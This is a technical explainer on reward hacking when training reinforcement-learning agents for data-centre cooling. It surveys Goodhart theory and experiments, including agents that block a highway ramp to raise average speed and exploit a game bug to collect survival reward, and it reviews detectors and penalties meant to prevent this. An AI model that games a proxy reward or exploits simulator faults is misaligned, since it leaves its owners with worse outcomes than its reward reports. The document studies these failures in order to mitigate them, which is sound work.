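A common solution is to hand control to a cautious fallback. Wang and colleagues tested one that set the supply air to 10 °C, the coldest setting, and the airflow to its maximum for 15 minutes after the hall exceeded its limit. Hundreds of violations still occurred over 50 simulated days, because the fallback reacted only after a violation had begun. It also uses a lot of power, since doubling the airflow takes about eight times the fan power.

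Even a rarely used fallback can cancel an agent's savings. Suppose the agent at the example facility cuts cooling power by 3%, from 350 to 339.5 kW, and the fallback uses 550 kW. If the fallback runs 5% of the time, average cooling power returns to 350 kW and PUE to 1.43. The designer should count the fallback's energy use in the agent's reward. Otherwise the agent has no incentive to avoid the conditions that trigger the fallback, and its reward will overstate the energy saved.

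The hard-constrained controller in the Smart Buildings study followed a less drastic rule, keeping the violation as small as possible and considering energy only after that. Pramita and O'Sullivan's simulator combines both kinds of constraint. The rules on switching generators are absolute, but demand can go unmet if the agent incurs a large penalty, so the agent always has a schedule it can carry out.

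### When the reward can equal the metric

Moving a requirement into a safety layer works only if the layer's model is accurate in conditions the plant has rarely or never operated in. Wang and colleagues found that a neural network trained on the old controller's records predicted overheating poorly, because the records contained no examples of it. Training it on data from random actions reduced its average error to below 0.5 °C, but collecting that data in a real hall would mean overheating the servers. Their physical model needed only the safe records and had an average error below 0.9 °C.

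With a regular workload, the layer that used this model allowed five violations in 50 simulated days, while layers with cruder temperature models allowed hundreds. Even the best version could not guarantee safety, because server load can change unpredictably after the layer has approved an action. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a standby cooling unit ready for such cases.

The model's accuracy matters even more when the reward contains only energy. If warmer racks save power, the agent will run them as warm as the layer allows, so they will often be at the limit. If the model's errors are equally likely in both directions, about half of the steps at the limit will end slightly above it. The designer then needs a safety margin, and at the example facility the first degree of margin adds 13 kW to power use. A more accurate model allows a smaller margin, so it can save energy without changing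 the reward.

The Singapore researchers did not take full advantage of their safety layer, because they kept temperature terms in the reward. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, an earlier paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues on the same system, gives the reward formula, which includes a bonus for keeping the hall at 21 °C, 11 °C below the safety limit. A 1 °C drift from that target lowered the reward as much as using another 39 kW, about half of the site's total power under the agent. In tests without the safety layer, agents used less power when the researchers removed this bonus.

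In another simulated hall, an agent rewarded only for saving energy used about 15% less power than a conventional feedback controller, but it often exceeded the limit on how much the servers could warm the air. With a safety layer, violations were rare or small and the saving was still about 14%, so the permitted actions there allowed nearly all of the saving.

Before training an agent, an owner can check for room for improvement by running the plant, or a good simulation of it, at the edge of its permitted range and comparing its power use with that of the current controller. If the difference is small, a better reward will not help much. The owner could instead check whether a fixed setpoint limit is stricter than the equipment requires, or improve the temperature model enough to reduce the safety margin. If the difference is large, total power is a safer reward than PUE, because a limit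 on rack temperature does not stop an agent from lowering PUE by making the server fans work harder.

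## Why pushing a proxy further can lower the true objective

Suppose the owner of the example facility saves the agent's policy halfway through training and again at the end, and compares both with the old controller. As before, the composite reward subtracts both cooling power divided by 350 kW and 5 times the share of steps in violation.

| Controller | Cooling power | Steps in violation | Reward | PUE |
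|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: old controller | 350 kW | 20% | −2.00 | 1.43 |
| B: agent halfway through training | 300 kW | 10% | −1.36 | 1.38 |
| C: agent at the end of training | 339.5 kW | 0.6% | −1.00 | 1.42 |

The reward rises throughout, but PUE first improves by 0.05 and then worsens by 0.04. An owner who saw only A and C might conclude that the plant had little energy to save, although B saved nearly five times as much as C.

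Whether C is a failure depends on what the owner wants. If only PUE matters, the second half of training did harm. But C also overheats racks in far fewer steps than B. It uses 39.5 kW more to do so, or 4.2 kW for each percentage point of violations it removes. The owner should prefer C if removing a percentage point is worth more than 4.2 kW to them, as it is under the reward's weighting, and B if it is worth less.

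### Why the path turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain such reversals with geometry. Every policy has an occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. In a model with 100 states and 5 actions, this list has 500 entries, so each policy corresponds to a point in 500-dimensional space. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid shape with flat faces.

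A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

where η(s, a) is the entry for action a in state s. The sum is linear, so each reward corresponds to a fixed direction in the space, and training moves the policy's point in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much they disagree, once both are restricted to the dimensions in which policies can differ. At 0° they rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90°, a step straight along the proxy's direction also increases the true reward.

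Training on a proxy therefore helps at first, while the point is inside the polytope. Eventually the point reaches a face, where the agent has stopped taking some action in some state. It can't continue straight ahead, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The path turns again at each new face, and the risk grows because the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases. This describes steepest ascent, which Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly.

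A reward with two terms can be plotted with the gain in the cooling term on the horizontal axis and the gain in the violation term on the vertical axis. A is at (0, 0), B at (0.14, 0.50) and C at (0.03, 0.97). The composite reward is the sum of the two gains, so it increases fastest at 45° to the axes. If the computing load is steady, PUE depends only on cooling power, so it improves only along the horizontal axis.

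Suppose B and C lie on the same edge of the region that the plant can reach, so that no policy beats B on both terms. From B, the agent can gain reward only by moving up the edge. At C, it has gained 0.47 in the violation term and lost 0.11 in the cooling term, so the reward is 0.36 higher, but PUE is worse.

The true reward can fall along an edge only if its angle from the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the edge's perpendicular. Here the perpendicular is 31.5° from the proxy and PUE is 45° from it, so PUE gets worse. An objective that weighted violations at more than 1.2, instead of the reward's 5, would be within 31.5° of the proxy and would improve from B to C. This threshold is equivalent to 4.2 kW per percentage point. The angles depend on how one scales the drawing, but the threshold does not. Karwowski and colleagues instead measure angles in the full space of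 occupancy measures.

Researchers ran 30,400 experiments to see how often optimising a proxy further lowers the true reward. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward at random and made proxies by mixing it in varying proportions with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and the drops were less severe when agents gave less weight to the future.

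Designers do not choose cooling rewards at random, so the 19.3% figure is not an estimate for data centres. The experiments show that the true objective can fall without a faulty sensor or software bug. When the proxy is a weighted sum, changing the weights changes its direction. Nearly correct weights make a drop less likely, but the theory gives no simple rule for how close they need to be.

### Stopping early

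The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer chooses θ, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward, and stops before a step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · (greatest possible gain per unit of distance)

Below this rate, at least one reward within the angle θ would fall.

In the drawing, the move from A to B gains reward at 87% of the greatest possible rate, and the move from B to C at 52%. With θ at 45°, the threshold is 71%, so the agent stops at B, which has the best PUE of the three. But the agent would also stop at B if the composite reward were exactly what the owner wanted, and the owner would then miss the improvement in reward from −1.36 to −1.00.

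In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in the true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the type of environment. About half of the runs in randomly generated environments lost almost nothing, while a quarter of the runs in a grid where the agent had to avoid falling off a cliff lost more than 70%. These losses occur because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even though most of the others would keep rising.

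The rule also offers no guarantee if the designer sets θ too low, and it requires the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate and noisy for a plant with many temperatures and settings. An owner who can measure PUE and violations can more simply test the saved policies and keep the best one. The rule is more useful for a goal that is hard to measure during training, such as a compressor's lifetime.

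### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. The composite reward is not an unhackable proxy for PUE, because the reward is higher for policy C but PUE is better for policy B.

Their main theorem applies to sets of policies with volume, meaning that the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction. In such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant. As the drawing shows, if the two rewards' directions are not parallel, some small movement raises one reward and lowers the other, and an agent with adjustable probabilities can make that movement. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not help, because they also form a set with volume.

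For a weighted sum, this means the weights have to be exactly right if the agent can trade one term against another. Suppose the owner's true weight on violations is 5.1 instead of 5. A policy that removes one percentage point of violations by using 17.7 kW more cooling lowers the composite reward by about 0.0005 and raises the true reward by about the same amount. This disagreement makes the pair of rewards hackable, although the harm is negligible.

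The definition of a hackable proxy counts every case where the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, however small or unlikely the reversal. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an agent trained on the proxy would rarely find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking.

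Proxies can do better when there are only a few policies to rank. Suppose a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values them equally. A reward for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Leaving rooms out is safe here if together they matter no more than any single room that remains. A composite reward that is unsafe to train on may also rank a few finished controllers correctly. It ranks controllers A and B in the same order as PUE does, but fails when C is included.

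Skalse and colleagues also stated that any finite set with at least two distinct occupancy measures has a useful unhackable proxy, one that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With only two controllers, for example, the measures always lie on one line, so two rewards that each distinguish between the controllers must rank them either the same way or in opposite orders.

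The same paper extends the argument to simulators, where the reward is correct but the model of the plant is wrong. This matters for cooling because most of these agents train in a simulator. Two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. Choosing from a finite list of policies can solve the problem for rewards, but does not reliably solve it for models.

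Even an agent rewarded for exactly the site's total power could end up with a worse controller if its simulator understated how much power the pumps use. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a weaker guarantee. If the designer tolerates small ranking errors, a short enough planning horizon rules out larger ones, but short horizons are poorly suited to cooling plants that react slowly.

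### Terms missing from the reward

If the reward omits a requirement, the agent has no reason to respect it, whereas even a wrongly weighted term would give it some reason. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which several attributes that a person values compete for limited resources, and the agent's reward includes only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes.

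A reward based on PUE omits water use. Suppose the example facility can replace part of its mechanical cooling with evaporation, in three steps that each save 50 kW. Each step uses more water per kilowatt-hour saved than the last. The owner values 10 litres of water as much as 1 kWh of electricity.

| Evaporative cooling | Cooling power | Water per extra kWh saved | PUE | Net benefit to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
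| None | 350 kW | | 1.43 | 0 kW |
| Low | 300 kW | 2 litres | 1.38 | 40 kW |
| Medium | 250 kW | 6 litres | 1.33 | 60 kW |
| High | 200 kW | 19 litres | 1.28 | 15 kW |

The net benefit is the electricity saved minus the value of the water. An agent rewarded only for PUE chooses the high setting, although the medium setting gives the owner four times the net benefit.

The high setting is still better than no evaporation, because the equipment can't use any more water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off, but this requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough. Pushing the world too far in any direction must also eventually become impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition. In a real plant, the size of the cooling tower or the water supply limits the damage.

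The theorem assumes that every attribute competes with the others, which isn't always true of a cooling plant. Slower fans are also quieter, so an agent rewarded for saving energy may reduce noise even if the reward has no noise term. The theorem also assumes that more of each rewarded attribute always earns more reward. An overheating penalty that is zero below the limit breaks this assumption, since an agent gains nothing by using water to cool racks that are already safe. The energy term has no such cut-off, so the agent will still use water to save power. The theorem also doesn't cover a composite reward that includes every relevant term but weights some wrongly.

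One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. If the designer caps water use at its current level, the agent cannot improve PUE by using more water. This is easy if the designer has thought of the attribute and much harder otherwise.

Another remedy is to update the reward during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that rewarding the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource guarantees an improvement for a while. In the water example, the designer could reward PUE alone up to the medium setting and then add a term for water. The guarantee assumes that the agent sacrifices an omitted attribute only when it gains something in return, and that it changes the plant slowly enough for the designer to react.

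Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate part of this process. They note that many cases of reward hacking arise because people misjudge how small rewards, or rewards for several objectives, add up over time. Their method trains an agent on the handwritten reward, then asks people to compare its runs with those of a reference controller. It uses their answers to learn a correction to the reward, which mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the original formula scored too highly and leaves other rewards unchanged where possible.

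Their theoretical guarantee applies when the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a run, as it would be for a composite reward with uncertain weights. A variant of the method then learns about as efficiently as an earlier method that also relied on people's preferences. If the owner of the example facility compared a week under C with a week under B and preferred B, the correction would in effect reduce the weight on violations. The guarantee does not hold if the owner preferred B for a reason the features leave out, such as noise.

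### Proxies that work under the old controller

Designers usually choose a reward because it seems to track their goal in ordinary operation. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount in states that the base policy never visits.

Take A as the base policy and energy as the goal. Suppose that under A the cooling term has a standard deviation of 0.3 from step to step and the violation term has one of 2. The correlation between the composite reward and its cooling term then depends on when the racks overheat:

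- If overheating is unrelated to cooling power, r is 0.15.
- If racks tend to overheat on hot afternoons, when cooling power is also high, r could be 0.60 (assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two penalties).
- If racks tend to overheat because the controller is cooling too little, r could be negative, and the reward would not count as a proxy for energy at all.

The value of 0.60 comes mostly from the weather, which the agent can't control, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Preventing overheating on hot afternoons may take more power.

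Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

G ≥ (1/r) · [g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here G is the gain in true reward over the base policy and g is the gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It sums, over all state-action pairs, the squared change in frequency divided by the old frequency, so it grows quickly when the agent often does things that were rare under the base policy.

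With r at 0.60, the composite reward has a standard deviation of about 2.17, so C's gain of 1.00 gives a g of 0.46, and the bound is positive only if χ² is below 0.33. If C spends 10% of its time at a setting that A used 1% of the time, χ² is at least 0.82, so the bound can't rule out that C uses more energy than A. It doesn't show that C is worse either, and C actually uses 3% less cooling power.

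The bound requires that the new policy take only actions the base policy sometimes took. If the old controller used fixed setpoints, any new setpoint breaks this condition. Laidlaw and colleagues have a version that compares only how often the two policies reach each state, which avoids the problem when the reward depends on the state alone.

They also turn the bound into a training method that penalises the agent for moving away from the base policy's occupancy measure. This prevented reward hacking in their simulations. Comparing the probabilities of individual actions would be simpler, but small changes in action can add up. A controller that runs the fans slightly slower at every step may look almost identical to the old one, even though it lets the hall become much warmer over several hours.

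If the old controller is wasteful, staying close to it may rule out the largest savings, because they may require settings it hardly ever used. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy can make the bound positive.

### Training for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their analysis gives a revised bound:

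G ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

For C, with χ² at 0.30, the original bound guarantees a saving of 4.1 kW and the revised one 4.4 kW. Both bounds are positive exactly when g² exceeds (1 − r²) · χ². The revised bound can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but only for controllers whose improvement the original bound also guarantees.

A second version of the method suits composite rewards better. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights, none of them negative. In a simplified example, suppose the owner's weight on violations could be anywhere between 1 and 5. Measured by the owner's own reward, the improvements over A are:

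| Weight on violations | B's improvement | C's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The worst case for both controllers is a weight of 1, where B is slightly better. An agent trained for the worst case would therefore choose B and give up 0.36 if the true weight turned out to be 5. This loss is large because the range of possible weights is so wide. An owner could reduce it by deciding roughly how much a violation matters.

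The worst-case weights also show which term the controller has neglected. But changing the weights cannot account for a missing term, such as water. The designer must also choose r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value.

### How much of the gain reaches the goal

More optimisation does not always do harm, even when a proxy is imperfect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal among candidates with ever higher proxy scores. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the goal's share of a high score is

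(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy and c is their covariance.

When a composite reward is judged by energy, the cooling term is the goal and the violation term is the discrepancy. If the two terms are independent and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 respectively across many candidate policies, the cooling term accounts for about 4% of the gain in reward. The goal improves slowly, much as it did between A and C.

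If safer policies tend to use more power, with a correlation of −0.5 between the two gains, the share becomes −7%, so the policies with the highest rewards use more energy than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. A composite reward with a large penalty term can easily violate that assumption.

When the assumption holds, the true objective keeps improving even though its correlation with the proxy fades to zero among the highest scorers. This case has been called benign. For example, a designer who trained 50 agents and compared only the five with the highest reward might find that the top one did not have the lowest PUE. The reward could still be useful, since all five could still have a lower PUE than the other 45.

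The outcome is worse when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, because very high proxy scores then come mostly from the discrepancy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak regime, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong one, in which it lowers the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong regime in which large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is low, so selecting for higher proxy scores drives the goal to its minimum.

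A composite reward made only of penalties can't rise above zero, so its violation term can't produce unlimited scores. A simulator fault could still make scores unlimited, for example if the simulator outputs negative power use at an unusual combination of settings. An agent that found the fault would gain far more reward from exploiting it than from actually reducing power use.

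## Experiments on proxy rewards in simulated control tasks

Most of the harm that researchers have measured in simulated control tasks came from rewards that looked sensible, in simulators that worked as intended. Agents also sometimes find faults in a simulator. In the Atari game River Raid, where the player flies a plane up a river, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. They then collected survival reward without firing a shot.

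The River Raid agents come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the founding study of the subject. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine proxies in four tasks and measured each agent's proxy reward and true reward.

### Nine proxies in four tasks

In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where the road narrows. In the pandemic task, it decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions on a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it gives insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is River Raid.

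Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three kinds. A proxy with the wrong weights includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the wrong concept uses a different quantity to represent the goal, or omits a relevant one. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of the system, such as the traffic near the ramp.

The table shows whether the true reward fell as the researchers made the agent's neural network larger, and whether behaviour changed suddenly at some size.

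| Task | Kind of error | Proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the ramp | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Weights | Too small a penalty for illness | No | No |
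| Pandemic | Concept | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Weights | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| River Raid | Concept | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Concept | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with the wrong concept and the only one with the wrong scope. The researchers chose these proxies because they were wrong, so five in nine does not estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, many of them by exploiting a reward. These accounts show that the problem persists, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate either.

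### What the agents learned to do

Liu and colleagues, who reused several of these tasks, give the weights in the rewards. For the highway ramp, the two formulas are

proxy = speed + acceleration + 0.1 · headway

true = commute + acceleration + 0.1 · headway

Higher is better for every term, so the commute term rises as journeys get shorter and the acceleration term rises as driving gets smoother. Headway is the gap between vehicles. The formulas differ only in their first term. Faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

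Small networks learned to merge the self-driving car into the traffic, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks learned to park the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. But the people on the ramp never arrived, so the average journey time got much worse.

Blocking the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars, and letting one merge slows all of them from 25 to 22 metres per second. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other 19 keep moving at 25 and the average is 23.75, which is 8% higher than 22. Once three cars are stuck, the average falls to 21.25, which is lower than if the cars had merged.

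The pandemic proxy leaves out a term altogether:

proxy = 10 · infections + 0.1 · restrictions + 0.01 · smoothness

true = 10 · infections + 10 · politics + 0.1 · restrictions + 0.01 · smoothness

Again, higher is better for every term. The missing political term has the same weight as the infections term and 100 times the weight of the term for looser restrictions, although the terms may differ in scale.

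Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for health and the economy. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because governments may face unrest if they impose restrictions before the public sees signs of an outbreak. Someone less concerned about unrest could reasonably prefer the larger networks' policy.

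In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as cost, putting an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. One avoided visit therefore pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment was still more expensive overall, so the true reward fell even though the patient was healthier.

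With one of the River Raid proxies, agents that did better on the proxy also did better on the true reward, except for those that froze the plane. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

### Four measures of capability

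Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit a bad reward more. They mainly varied the size of the network, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In these experiments they found sudden changes, which they call phase transitions, where the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward dropped once the network reached a certain size. Results from smaller networks were little help in predicting this.

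Three further experiments varied something else:

- Training time: in River Raid, with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.
- Precision of actions: in traffic, the researchers rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
- Quality of information: in the pandemic task, more random testing gave the agent a better picture of infections. The proxy reward showed no clear trend, while the true reward tended to fall slightly.

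The River Raid result complicates the count of five in nine. The table lists that proxy as harmless because a larger network did not lower the true reward, but longer training did lower it. In the traffic and pandemic experiments, the training reward hardly changed while the outcome got worse, so anyone monitoring only the training reward could miss the decline.

### Correlation and anomaly detection as safeguards

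Checking that a proxy correlates with the true objective can fail to catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of each agent, once very early in training and once when the agent's proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually strongly positive both times, though lower in the trained agent, and reward hacking still occurred. Only the proxy that replaced journey time with speed had a negative correlation.

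Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same pair of rewards. They calculated it over individual moments of human-like driving, whereas Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of their own agents. The correlation between two rewards therefore also depends on the policy that produced the data.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compare a new policy with a trusted one that a person has checked. As the new policy runs, the detectors measure at regular intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. A large difference suggests that something has gone wrong.

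The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it rates a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector that averaged the differences over a run scored 89% for the lane-change proxy but 53% for the blocked ramp and 45% for the pandemic proxy without political cost. Another, which used the range of the differences, scored 88% on that pandemic proxy but 57% when the reward covered only speeds near the ramp. Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task. Each test used only 10 to 23 policies, which one of the researchers had labelled as acceptable or problematic.

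### Keeping the agent close to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues used the trusted policy during training instead. They reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and added a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it. Each task has a base policy, which imitates a standard model of human driving in the traffic task and a conventional feedback controller in the glucose task.

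A later study swapped the two rewards in the glucose task, making health risk the true reward and cost the proxy. Training on cost then harmed health, just as training on health had raised cost in the earlier study. The two goals conflict, though neither formula is defective in itself, so whether the result counts as reward hacking or success depends on which goal the researchers call true.

The agent maximises

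J(π, proxy) − λ · √χ²

where J(π, proxy) is the policy's proxy return and χ² is the same divergence from the base policy as in their bound:

χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

Here μ is the occupancy measure. Raising the share of time the agent spends on something from 50% to 59% adds 0.016 to χ², while raising it from 1% to 10% adds 0.81.

No one can list these shares for a realistic task, so a second neural network learns to tell the agent's states and actions from the base policy's, and its output gives the ratio μ_new/μ_base. The algorithm then lowers the reward at each step in proportion to that ratio. Human drivers almost never stop on the ramp for minutes, so the ratio is very large for a car that does, and the penalty removes the benefit of blocking.

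The table compares this penalty with a simpler one that limits changes in the probabilities of individual actions. Each figure is the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
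| Proxy, limited change in action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, limited change in occupancy measure | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did severe damage in every task. Laidlaw and colleagues had tuned the training settings partly to ensure this, so the second row shows what the penalties had to prevent but is little evidence of how often such damage occurs.

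Agents penalised for departing from the base policy's occupancy measure outperformed the base policy in every task. In the traffic and glucose tasks, they achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, they achieved only 11%, and the best variant that Laidlaw and colleagues tried reached 21%. Staying near the base policy prevented the harm there but gave up most of the possible benefit. In the tomato grid, the penalised agent beat the agent trained on the true reward, so the latter evidently had not found the best policy.

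Limiting action probabilities worked nearly as well in the traffic task but brought no improvement in the glucose task, where small changes in action add up. Over 20 simulated days, giving slightly lower doses than the base policy pushes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The theory behind the method sets the strength λ to σ · √(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. In the traffic, glucose and tomato-grid tasks, the best strength was 0.2σ. The formula would give that value only if r were 0.98, a correlation that few designers could assume.

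The results also depended heavily on this choice:

| Strength relative to the best | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −54.4 | −93.3 |
| Best | −1.15 | −47.5 |
| Five times | −1.85 | −113.3 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −2.28 | −72.6 |

In the traffic task, a penalty that was too weak prevented almost none of the damage, while one that was too strong still beat the base policy. In the glucose task, however, the strongest penalty did worse than the base policy, so erring on the strong side isn't always safe. In theory, that penalty should have kept the agent close to the base policy, so training probably became unreliable.

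Laidlaw and colleagues found the best strengths by measuring the true reward. The method is more useful when the true reward can't be measured during training, but users then have to rely on an estimate of r.

### Remedies from later experiments

Liu and colleagues train agents for the worst case among all possible true rewards that have a given correlation, r, with the proxy. They tested these agents on the same tasks and chose r by comparing worst-case results, which did not require the true reward. Their agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual true reward.

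Liu and colleagues also found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited some situations that the base policy had never reached. This happened because the network that estimates the ratio had received too few updates to detect them, and training it for longer greatly reduced such visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar situations, but they could not rule out that it had missed some.

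The version of their method designed for rewards that are weighted sums of known terms did best when the true reward had that form, but did worse when the true reward included a term absent from training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues corrected the proxy instead of restraining the agent. Their method learns from comparisons between the agent's runs and a reference policy's runs, and it produced agents that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including a version of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The advantage was statistically significant in every task except traffic. The method remained competitive even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, which suggests the reference only has to provide a useful contrast.

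The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, not from people. Real engineers comparing two weeks of plant data would be less consistent, although the researchers also tested noisier answers. When the researchers kept training on the corrected reward, results held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose task.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, takes a different approach and makes the agent sceptical of rewards that it cannot estimate reliably. The agent picks the action with the highest score

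score = μ / (1 + λ · (α · σ_m + β · σ_h))

Here μ is the average of several networks' estimates of an action's value, σ_m is how much those estimates disagree, and σ_h is how much the people rating the reward disagree. The constants λ, α and β set how strongly disagreement counts.

This cut visits to traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274, in a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that give a tempting reward. A second set of results for the same grid size lists 141 and 10 visits, so the percentage is more trustworthy than the counts. On a smaller grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0. Singha reports that the average gap between observed and true return shrank to 3.2, but the published averages for the two, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart.

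The design of the test also favoured the method. Singha simulated three human raters and made one of them rate the traps erratically, so disagreement was highest where the reward was wrong. When the method used only the networks' disagreement, the agent still visited traps about 75% less often than an ordinary agent. This figure is more relevant to a plant, where a formula calculates the reward and there are no raters to disagree. A formula with a wrong weight can still give consistent rewards, so the networks may agree on a misleading value.

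The score is also a problem for cooling because it divides the estimated value by a larger number when uncertainty is higher, which lowers a positive value but brings a negative one closer to zero. If two actions both have an estimated value of −2 and uncertainty doubles the divisor for one of them, its score becomes −1, so the agent prefers the uncertain action. Composite rewards made of penalties are never positive, so a designer would first have to add a constant, and the choice of constant would affect how strongly the agent avoids uncertainty.

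Singha also tested simulated walking robots. In one task, ordinary agents reached returns of around 350, while the sceptical agent stayed near 110, about the same as a reference policy trained to walk without jerky movements. The gap is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because a higher return could also mean better walking.

### What carries over to data centre cooling

Of these tasks, glucose control is the most like cooling. The agent acts every five minutes, its actions take effect after a delay, and it has to keep a slowly changing quantity within a safe range while saving money. Limiting action probabilities failed in this task, which is a warning for owners who compare a new cooling controller with the old one setting by setting. Comparing how often the racks reach each temperature would be safer.

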